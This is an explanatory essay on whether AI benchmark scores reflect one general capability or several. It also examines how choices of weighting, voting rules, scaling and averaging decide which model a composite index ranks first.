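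Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, which *principal component analysis* summarizes. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the benchmark scores with the most variance, or spread, across models. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance and is uncorrelated with the first. If all 12 benchmarks measured the same thing, the first component would capture all of the variance, while if they were unrelated, each component would capture about a twelfth. With only two benchmarks and a positive correlation of r, the first component captures (1 + r)/2 of the variance, so even a weak correlation of 0.2 gives it 60%.

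*Factor analysis* begins with an assumption about where the scores come from. In the simplest version, a model's score on benchmark j is

score = λⱼ × f + eⱼ

Here f is the model's hidden ability, or factor, λⱼ is the benchmark's *loading*, which measures how strongly the score depends on that ability, and eⱼ is everything specific to the benchmark, including luck. If there are several factors, each has its own term and loading. Factors account only for the variation that benchmarks share, while components also include variation specific to single benchmarks. This is why some studies report a share of the "total" variance and others a share of the "common" variance, and the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

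A *general factor* is a single dimension that accounts for most of the variation that many tests share. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904, when he noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others and proposed a general intelligence to explain it. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component typically captures 40–60% of the variance in human test scores.

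Researchers still have to decide how many dimensions are real. A common check is *parallel analysis*, which repeats the calculation on random numbers and keeps only the dimensions larger than those the random numbers produce.

### The case for one ability

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, the correlation across categories should be far lower than the correlation within them.

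In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the 12 largest ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmarks. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Burnham estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look somewhat tidier than they are.

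*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The choice of benchmarks may partly explain this result. As the paper points out, many of them measure the same thing, and they can't reveal an ability that none of them tests.

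The formula behind the ECI offers another check, because it predicts all of a model's scores from one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. That is a good result for a single number, although predicting scores already used to fit the formula is easier than predicting new ones.

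### The case for several

Burnham's second component was much smaller than the first, and only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. The remaining components looked like noise. The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a computer) and a factory-building game had large positive weights on the second component, while a video test, a visual physics test and the hardest tier of FrontierMath had large negative weights. A model with a high value on this component is therefore better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its general level would suggest.

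Burnham showed this to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

Ho and colleagues found a similar split by looking at where their one-number formula mispredicted scores. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, its predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a multimodal test, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. Both analyses use essentially the same collection of scores, so this result doesn't independently confirm Burnham's finding.

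Claudiness also describes models only up to 2025, and developers can change their priorities. OpenAI now has the best results in operating a computer, which used to be one of the strengths that distinguished a Claude-like profile.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report the largest count of separate abilities. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks that looked alike sometimes belonged to different factors. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA belonged to the graduate-level reasoning factor and TriviaQA mainly to the factor for finding evidence in documents.

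The eight factors were fairly stable. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, the factors shifted by less than 14 degrees (90 degrees would mean an unrelated direction). With six or seven factors, distinct skills merged, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. The profiles also showed very different strengths in two models with almost identical overall ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers.

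Eight factors or one dominant factor can nevertheless describe the same data. A plot of each model's mathematics score against its programming score might show a long, thin cloud of points along the diagonal. We can describe that cloud by its length and width, which gives one large dimension and one small one, or by the two original axes, which share the length between them. Maimon and colleagues assumed that the skills are uncorrelated, which spreads any general ability over all eight factors, so their count doesn't show that general ability is weak. Most of their models were also small or old, and the tasks were mainly reading, question answering and summarizing, so the factors don't match the domains in which companies compete now.

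A four-ability version of the ECI, built in late summer 2026, matches those domains more closely. For each benchmark, it multiplies a model's four abilities by four weights, adds the results and compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The abilities that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and performance on older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores better than a one-number index.

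However, the table of scores behind it was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. They agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions: that human experts are at least as good as less expert people at everything, and that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs disagreed with the rest about agentic ability in the human groups and in 18 older or small models. Nobody has run the main older tests on the current leaders, so their values for those tests come mostly from the assumptions.

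Another reason to be careful with the four-ability version is that it includes people as test-takers. People find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science hard, and many models show the opposite pattern. A table of scores for both people and models would need extra dimensions even if every AI company's models had the same profile.

### How a shared trend creates a general factor

Many of these studies mix models from several years, and this alone can produce a strong general factor. Suppose a model's skill in mathematics and its skill in programming are each the sum of two parts. One part is a trend that both skills share, because later models have more computing power, better data and better training methods. The other part is specific to each skill, and a model's mathematics part is unrelated to its programming part.

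Across several years of models, let the trend have a variance of 9 and each skill's own part a variance of 1. The correlation between the skills is the shared variance divided by the total variance of each skill:

9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

Now take only the models from one season. The trend has had little time to move, so let its variance be 0.25. The companies still differ as much as before in what their models are relatively good at, so the other variances stay at 1:

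0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2

The skills haven't changed, but the correlation has almost vanished. The first component's share of the variance falls from 95% to 60%, compared with the 50% that two unrelated skills would give.

The effect on rankings is just as large. If all the parts follow bell curves, the chance that one of two randomly chosen models is better at both skills is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. This is 86% for models from all years but 56% for models from one season, close to the 50% expected if the skills were uncorrelated. A strong general factor across years therefore doesn't show that one rival dominates another today.

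Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models the same way, so including models this far apart raises the correlations between benchmarks. Another of Epoch's benchmarks covers only models released since December 2024, and rankings can differ more within that range.

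In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, the trend over time accounted for some of the general factor, but most of it remained after he removed the trend. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

Krakauer also looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the next half-year, and 0.43 among four released after that. The decline looks like growing specialization since the arrival of reasoning models, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish it.

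Time alone doesn't explain the 0.90, because the figure comes from a period of about a year. Models released in the same year can still differ greatly in ability. Llama 2, for example, came out four months after GPT-4 and was much weaker. Size is one reason for such gaps, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that a general factor can largely reflect model size. On a public leaderboard of open-weight models, the dominant factor tracked the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Removing the expected effect of size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

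The trend in the example can therefore stand for anything that improves every skill at once, such as a later date, a bigger model or more computing power. Rival companies' flagship models from the same season are similar in all of these respects, so a general factor from a broad sample is least informative about them.

### A test on 2026 models

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful study of recent models. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data, then took a snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The snapshot contained 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all of the study's 12 benchmarks. Four benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The other eight cover science, academic knowledge, scientific and terminal coding, long documents and following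 instructions.

| Question | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does one factor dominate? | More than 50% of common variance | Yes, 74.5% |
| Does that factor track release date? | Date explains at least 30% of it | Yes, 50.5% |
| Does adjusting for date shrink it? | By at least 15 points | Narrowly missed, 14.9 points |
| Do the four work benchmarks form their own factor? | Parallel analysis supports one | No |
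| Do several factors predict work scores better than one index? | 95% interval above zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Yes, with linear methods |

To adjust for date, Zhu measured how much better or worse each model did than expected from its release date, then repeated the factor analysis on those differences. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with no effect of date or a very large one. With only one configuration per model (89 models), the share fell 24.1 points from 90.2%.

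These shares come from a three-factor version of the analysis, although parallel analysis supported only one factor. With one factor, its share would be 100% by definition. The evidence for a single dominant dimension was strong. The first component captured as much variance as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, and the second captured as much as 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to stand out from random data.

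Zhu then predicted each benchmark's scores from the other 11, using either the average of those 11 or three factors. For the four work benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Predictions improved clearly for three of the four work benchmarks. The factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better, so the extra information wasn't specific to paid work.

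The result held only for linear methods, which predict a score by adding up weighted inputs. With methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups, the factors did worse than the average on all four work benchmarks. Zhu trusts the linear methods more because they made smaller errors, and trees often do badly with as few as 96 cases. The result would still be stronger if it held for both kinds of method.

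The two tests give different results partly because a second ability has to be large to stand out in a factor analysis of 96 configurations, while even a small one can improve predictions. One dimension probably explains most of the variation in scores, and a few smaller ones are real but hard to identify.

Zhu's main set of benchmarks also leaves out the areas where a second dimension would be easiest to find. It has no multimodal test, because including the only candidate would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to 66 at most, and it has no dedicated mathematics test. Vision and mathematics are the two abilities at the negative end of Claudiness, so the study could easily have missed the clearest known difference between companies' models.

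Adjusting for date doesn't remove size differences between models released in the same month either. The 59.6% still includes the gap between small, cheap models and flagships, which is relevant to a buyer choosing between price levels but not to a comparison of flagships. Zhu advises comparing models within one release window, because a ranking of models released months apart is largely a ranking by date.

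### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

A general factor is a pattern in scores that could have different causes, and Burnham describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each must be improved separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of them.

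Burnham sees Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, though they should have been if improving one ability improved all the others. Claude's mathematics scores rose sharply in 2026. That rise fits either explanation, since Anthropic may have targeted mathematics specifically or improved the model overall.

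Training experiments can separate the two explanations better than scores can, because a researcher can train a model in one domain and test it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. One copy learned by imitating worked solutions from a larger model. Another used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. These are some of the scores, in percent:

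| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (hallucination) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods raised mathematics scores by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning also raised programming scores by 11 points, while imitation made the model much worse at programming and at following instructions. The reinforcement learning results resemble the deep world, where practice in mathematics makes a model better at nearly everything.

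Ability looked less general in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, where Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's scores rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't raise its scores on every task.

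Their explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers. They had Qwen attempt each of 240 questions 16 times before and after training, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In an idealized version of their theory, training keeps only the strategies that earn the most reward on the practice problems and doesn't change the relative odds between them.

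Suppose that on a new task a model uses algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and analogy 20%, and that mathematics training rewards algebra and search equally while eliminating analogy. If only search works on the new task, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. If only analogy works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore raise performance on one task and lower it on another, and it can have opposite effects on two models with different initial mixes of methods.

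Transfer between domains also depends on what a model learned before reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covered six domains with 92,000 training examples. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained in other domains, and these subjects are common in the text models first learn from. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables are rarer in that text, and models had to train on them directly to make real progress.

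How well training transfers between two domains also depends on which one the model was trained on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in each of four domains and tested them in the other three. Statistical bounds on their performance improved in nine of the 12 combinations. Mathematics training appeared to help in every other domain, while training on database queries was the least useful preparation for mathematics.

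These gains are weaker evidence for the deep explanation than they first appear. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The models must already have had much of the mathematical ability, and the training mainly brought it out. That ability came from earlier training on enormous amounts of text, which could have taught many separate skills at once. Easy transfer late in training is therefore compatible with a contingent world in which the developer had already trained most of the skills.

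There is clearer evidence in agentic work that ability carries over from one set of tasks to another. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks, and it improved on all six outside coding benchmarks they tried. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. It completed five of 20 very long projects that were unlike anything in its training, up from one before.

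Mehta and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training and concluded that it had mainly become better at finishing tasks, rather than more knowledgeable. It had improved at covering every requirement, testing more than the obvious cases and not breaking what already worked. These habits should help outside programming too. In earlier work by the same group, training on non-programming office tasks raised another model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. The group works at Surge AI, which builds training tasks of this kind and so has an interest in the result.

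This would explain the shape of Claudiness. Training heavily on agentic coding also improves a company's office agents, because both kinds of work need the same habits, but it helps little with pictures. Even one visual skill may not carry over well to another. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on single multi-turn visual games, and they mostly improved little at other games and sometimes got worse.

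The evidence fits something between the two worlds Burnham describes. Abilities come in clusters, and work on one ability in a cluster makes the others easier to improve. But all of these experiments used open-weight models, most of them small, and trained them on far fewer kinds of tasks than a leading company would. Transfer may be broader in larger models, but outsiders can't check because they don't know which tasks the leading models were trained on.

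Burnham suggests another test: whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained for follow general capability. Humanity's Sixth Sense, the October 2026 test of everyday pictures and clips, comes fairly close to being such a benchmark, although nobody outside the companies can rule out that some models had trained on similar material. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of the ECI that month, so they should have scored similarly if benchmarks reflect a single ability. Instead, Astra was well ahead, and Opus 5.5 was closer to Gemini 3.8 Flash than to Astra. Opus 5.5 fell behind on images, as earlier Claude models had in Burnham's data.

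## How does the weighting of domains decide who leads?

When no model dominates, somebody has to decide how much each domain counts, and that decision can settle which model comes first. Take three invented models from three developers, with scores out of 100:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 72 |
| B | 80 | 88 | 65 |
| C | 70 | 74 | 90 |

A leads in coding by 10 points, B in mathematics by 14 and C in multimodal work by 18. These are the weighted averages under four sets of weights:

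| Weights (coding / mathematics / multimodal) | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.0 | C |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 82.4 | 78.6 | 74.8 | A |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 74.4 | 81.8 | 76.4 | B |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 82.8 | C |

With equal weights, C leads by only a third of a point, even though there are double-digit gaps between developers in individual domains. Much smaller changes in weight than those in the table can reverse the equal-weight order. If coding gets 36% of the weight and the other two domains get 32% each, A scores 77.84, B 77.76 and C 77.68.

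The arithmetic behind this is simple. Moving a share of the weight from one domain to another changes the gap between two models by

share moved × (gap in the domain that gains weight − gap in the domain that loses it)

The more two developers' profiles differ, the more a shift in weights can change the gap between their overall scores. A is 20 points ahead of C in coding and 18 behind in multimodal work, so moving one percentage point of weight from multimodal work to coding shifts the gap in A's favor by 0.01 × 38, or 0.38 points. With equal weights, C leads A by 0.67 points, so moving less than two percentage points of weight is enough to erase that lead.

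Equal weights are not neutral, because they assume that a point in coding is worth as much as a point in multimodal work. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) wrote that benchmarks generally follow "unspoken utilitarian principles" when they rank systems by their mean score, and proposed using voting rules instead.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

The simplest voting rule compares models in pairs, counting the domains each one wins and ignoring the size of the gaps. A beats B in coding and multimodal work, B beats C in coding and mathematics, and C beats A in mathematics and multimodal work. Each model wins one comparison by two domains to one and loses the other, so there is no leader. A knockout contest would produce a winner, but only because of the order of the matches. The model that skips the first round always wins, so C wins if A and B meet first, and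 A wins if B and C meet first.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, with three voters in place of the three domains. Three random rankings of three models produce a cycle only once in 18 times, so the example is not typical, but cycles do occur in real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports one among older models on a formal logic test, with accuracy, response time and output length as the voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length.

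Researchers looking for such cycles found them in 51 of the test suite's 57 subjects. Across all the combinations of models and measures they tried, majority voting gave a consistent ranking about 94% of the time. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Cycles are a problem mainly when the criteria have little to do with each other.

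The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns several rankings into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, which translate to benchmarks as follows:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
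- *Weak Pareto*: if one model beats another in every domain, it ranks higher overall.
- *Nondictatorship*: no single domain settles every comparison in which it separates two models, whatever the other domains show.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two models depends only on how those two rank against each other in each domain.

With three or more models, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second because it can produce a cycle. Ranking the models by mathematics alone fails the fourth. Counting head-to-head wins, as many leaderboards do, fails the fifth.

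The example shows how that last failure happens. Across the three head-to-head comparisons in each domain, A, B and C win three each in total, so they tie. Suppose a fourth model, D, scores 85 in coding and 60 in the other two domains. A beats D in all three domains and rises to six wins, while B and C each beat D in two and rise to five. Adding D makes A the sole leader, even though D is worse than A in every domain and the scores of A, B and C have not changed.

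Gordienko and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They ranked 15 models on a history test by their average position for accuracy, time and length, and then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, falling behind GPT-3.5. Similar reversals were possible in 44 of the 57 subjects. *Better than Average* (2021) studied a related rating method that treats individual test questions as voters, but found no such reversals in its data when a test had more than ten questions.

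When majority voting gives no consistent ranking and no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside the group. Here the shortlist would include A, B and C but not D. The head-to-head results don't justify narrowing it further.

### Where the voting analogy breaks down

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it does not prove that a composite index built from benchmark scores, which carry more information, is impossible. A plain average of scores passes the test that head-to-head counting failed because of D, since A's average stays at 77.3 whoever else takes part. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) credits Ralph Keeney with proving in 1976 that averaging ratings satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task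 Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem only to benchmarks that combine rankings.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each voter prefers something isn't enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. The strengths also have to be comparable from one voter to the next. For benchmarks, this means we need to know how many points in mathematics a point in coding is worth.

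Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to treat scores as grades, like "good" or "poor", and rank models by their median grade. B's median score is 80, C's is 74 and A's is 72, so B leads. This method doesn't require comparing the sizes of the gaps between scores, but an 80 still has to mean the same grade in every domain. If each domain has its own standard for what counts as good, a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

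The nondictatorship condition also makes more sense for people than for domains. Letting one citizen decide everything is unfair to the rest, but a software company that ranks models by coding alone treats nobody unfairly, and its ranking is coherent.

### Counting the weightings

An index could report how often each model leads across all possible sets of weights, instead of choosing one set. Operations researchers have a method for this called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998. As *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes it, a computer draws a random set of weights, ranks the options, and repeats this many times. It then calculates how often each option took each place, and the average weights in the draws where that option came first.

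For three domains, cutting a stick at two random points gives suitable weights. The lengths of the three pieces always add up to the whole stick, and every combination is equally likely. With only three models, no simulation is even necessary. The possible weightings form a triangle, the lines along which two models tie divide it into three regions, and each model's share is the area of its region:

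| Model | Share of weightings in which it leads | Average weights when it leads (coding / mathematics / multimodal) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28.5% | 63 / 16 / 21 |
| B | 33.5% | 25 / 60 / 15 |
| C | 38.0% | 18 / 24 / 58 |

The table is much more informative than "C leads with 78.0". C leads under more weightings than any other model, but its rivals together lead under most of them. The last column shows what a reader would have to care about to prefer each model.

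The cycle survives even here. A beats B under 54% of weightings, B beats C under 54%, and C beats A under 56%.

The 38% is the share of possible weightings that put C first, not the probability that C is the best model, and real users' priorities may not be spread evenly over those weightings. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applied SMAA to rankings of countries, notes that evenly spread weights suit a complete lack of information about what matters. Even in that case, dividing the domains differently changes the result, just as it does when counting wins. If the index splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and each model gets its old mathematics score in both, mathematics receives half the weight on average instead of a third. B's share then rises from 33% to 60%, while C's falls to 27% and A's to 13%.

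The method is more useful when people partly agree on the weights. If they agree only that coding should get the largest weight, A leads in 84% of the remaining weightings. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) describes how SMAA can also draw the scores from probability distributions, so that the shares reflect measurement error as well as disagreement about weights.

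### What a point is worth

All of this takes the scores at face value. But suppose somebody replaces the mathematics test with a harder or an easier one, and the models finish in the same order on all three versions:

| Mathematics test | Mathematics scores (A / B / C) | Equal-weight averages (A / B / C) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 / 88 / 74 | 77.3 / 77.7 / 78.0 | C |
| Harder | 30 / 60 / 35 | 64.0 / 68.3 / 65.0 | B |
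| Easier | 97 / 99 / 98 | 86.3 / 81.3 / 86.0 | A |

The models and weights are the same in both cases, and B is always best at math. With the harder test, B's math lead is large enough to put it first in the overall index. With the easier test, the lead is so small that it hardly affects the index. The gap in points between models therefore depends on the test as well as on the models.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that this problem affects every measure of AI capability. If one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Scores indicate rank fairly well but are a poor guide to the size of the gap. A point can also be worth different amounts at different levels. For an autopilot, almost all the value may lie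 in the last fraction of a percent, because anything less reliable is useless. For scientific breakthroughs, a success rate barely above zero could be transformative, and further gains would be a bonus.

A common remedy is to rescale each domain so that its worst model scores 0 and its best scores 100. In the original example this gives A an average of 42.7, B 50.0 and C 40.7, so C drops from first place to last. Rescaling still weights the domains, because dividing each one by its spread ranks the models the same way as weighting the original scores 34% for coding, 38% for mathematics and 27% for multimodal work. C drops because its best domain had the widest spread and so received the smallest weight. A weak new model could change these weights again by stretching one domain's range, which brings back the problem with D.

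The ECI uses an S-shaped curve to put easy and hard tests on a common scale, but Lewis objects that the shape of the curve then determines the distances between models. A straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits the ECI's data about as well but would give different distances. Lewis grants that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend. It matters more for the small gaps between leading models, which people look at when they ask who is ahead.

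Even if each domain had a perfect unit of measurement, we would still have to decide how many units of mathematics equal one unit of coding. Lewis finds no canonical answer to questions of this kind. One response, proposed in *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, is to track concrete milestones separately instead of combining them into an overall number. That works well for describing progress, but it doesn't help someone who has to pick one model.

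### When a strength can't make up for a weakness

In a weighted average, a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. With equal weights, a specialist with scores of 100, 100 and 10 averages 70 and beats a generalist who scores 65 in every domain. The right ranking depends on whether the domains can substitute for one another or are all necessary.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that makes this choice explicit. For scores s₁ to sₙ,

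generalized mean = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the *geometric mean*, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

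| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (100, 100, 10) | 70 | 46 | 25 | 10 |
| Generalist (65, 65, 65) | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The aggregation method matters less for A, B and C, because none of them scores very low in any domain. C still comes first on the geometric and harmonic means. On the minimum, A and C tie at 70 and B is last with 65, even though B comes first on the median.

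Fourati applied these averages to published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains, where 100% would match a well-educated adult. GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58%, but its geometric mean was 16% and its harmonic mean was close to zero, mainly because it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

GPT-5's 16% depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean with a zero in it is always zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth. Making that number ten times larger would have raised GPT-5's score to about 20% without any change in what the model could do. The minimum, as Fourati points out, changes only when the weakest domain improves, so even enormous progress everywhere else would not affect it. Fourati's own measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. This avoids choosing a single value of p but still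 requires choosing a range.

The geometric mean partly solves the scale problem. A change of units, such as doubling every score in a domain, multiplies all the models' geometric means by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their order. The order can still change if a harder test stretches some gaps more than others.

Strict averages suit a single system that needs all its abilities at once. An office agent that writes excellent code but can't read the screen will fail at a job that requires both. Strict averages are less suited to comparing developers, because a customer can often use one company's model for code and another's for images. In that case, a developer's weakness in one domain doesn't reduce the value of its strength in another.

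### More diversity, less stability

Benchmark designers usually want many different tasks, so that no narrow skill decides the result. Zhang and Hardt found a drawback to this variety. They measured a benchmark's *diversity* on a scale from 0, when every task ranks the models identically, to 1, when the rankings show no overall agreement. The A, B, C example scores 1 because each model comes first once, second once and third once.

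They compared this with *sensitivity*, which measures how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should be irrelevant. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced part of a task's answer key with random answers. This shrinks all the gaps on that task in the same proportion, which in effect lowers the task's weight but leaves the models in the same order on that task. Randomizing half of the multimodal answer key in the example would halve the gaps there, putting B first and C last overall.

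Zhang and Hardt then searched for the mix of noise that disturbed each ranking most. Across seven widely used benchmarks and a few artificial comparison cases, diversity and sensitivity correlated at 0.96. SuperGLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and no model could move by more than a third of the leaderboard. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and a model could move by 86%.

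For 11 benchmarks that combine rankings, the study took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones, as with D above. On more than half of these benchmarks, these additions could move a model by at least half the positions in the top group. The correlation with diversity was weaker here, at 0.61.

These are worst cases, since the search could randomize 99% or more of a task's answer key, and no sensible designer would weight tasks so unevenly. But when at least half of every answer key had to stay intact, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move by 45% of the list's length. The trade-off, with its correlation of 0.96, is also partly expected, because weights can change the order only to the extent that tasks rank the models differently. Adding more domains to a broad index of AI capability therefore can't avoid the problem, since the domains that add new information also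 make the ranking depend on their weights.

### When a composite is justified

The best defense of composite indices is that scores in different domains are often highly correlated, as they are among models of very different ages and sizes. Suppose one index weights two domains 50/50 and another weights them 80/20, and the scores in both domains follow bell curves with the same spread. If the correlation between the domains is 0.9, the two indices disagree about which of two randomly chosen models is better only 4% of the time. If it is 0.2, they disagree 15% of the time. A composite is therefore a sound way to compare a current flagship with a model two years older, but it is much less reliable for comparing two flagships released in the same month.

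Gordienko and colleagues make a similar point about Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. Real measures don't produce every combination. When they mostly agree, or when the models line up along a single trade-off such as size, majority voting gives a consistent ranking and the theorem's impossibility result doesn't apply. They advise checking whether the measures fit one of these patterns before publishing a ranking. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, majority voting gave a consistent ranking for only 40 of 80 datasets, although on another 21 one model still beat every other.

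A composite is also justified when its weights follow a stated purpose, even if the domains are unrelated. A company that knows how its work divides between coding, mathematics and multimodal work can weight the scores to match, provided that an extra point is worth about the same to it at every score level. The weights can be approximate. If mathematics and multimodal work share the remaining weight equally, A is the right choice whenever coding gets more than 35.5%, so a company that is unsure whether coding makes up half or three quarters of its work can still choose A.

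## Why do published indices name different leaders?

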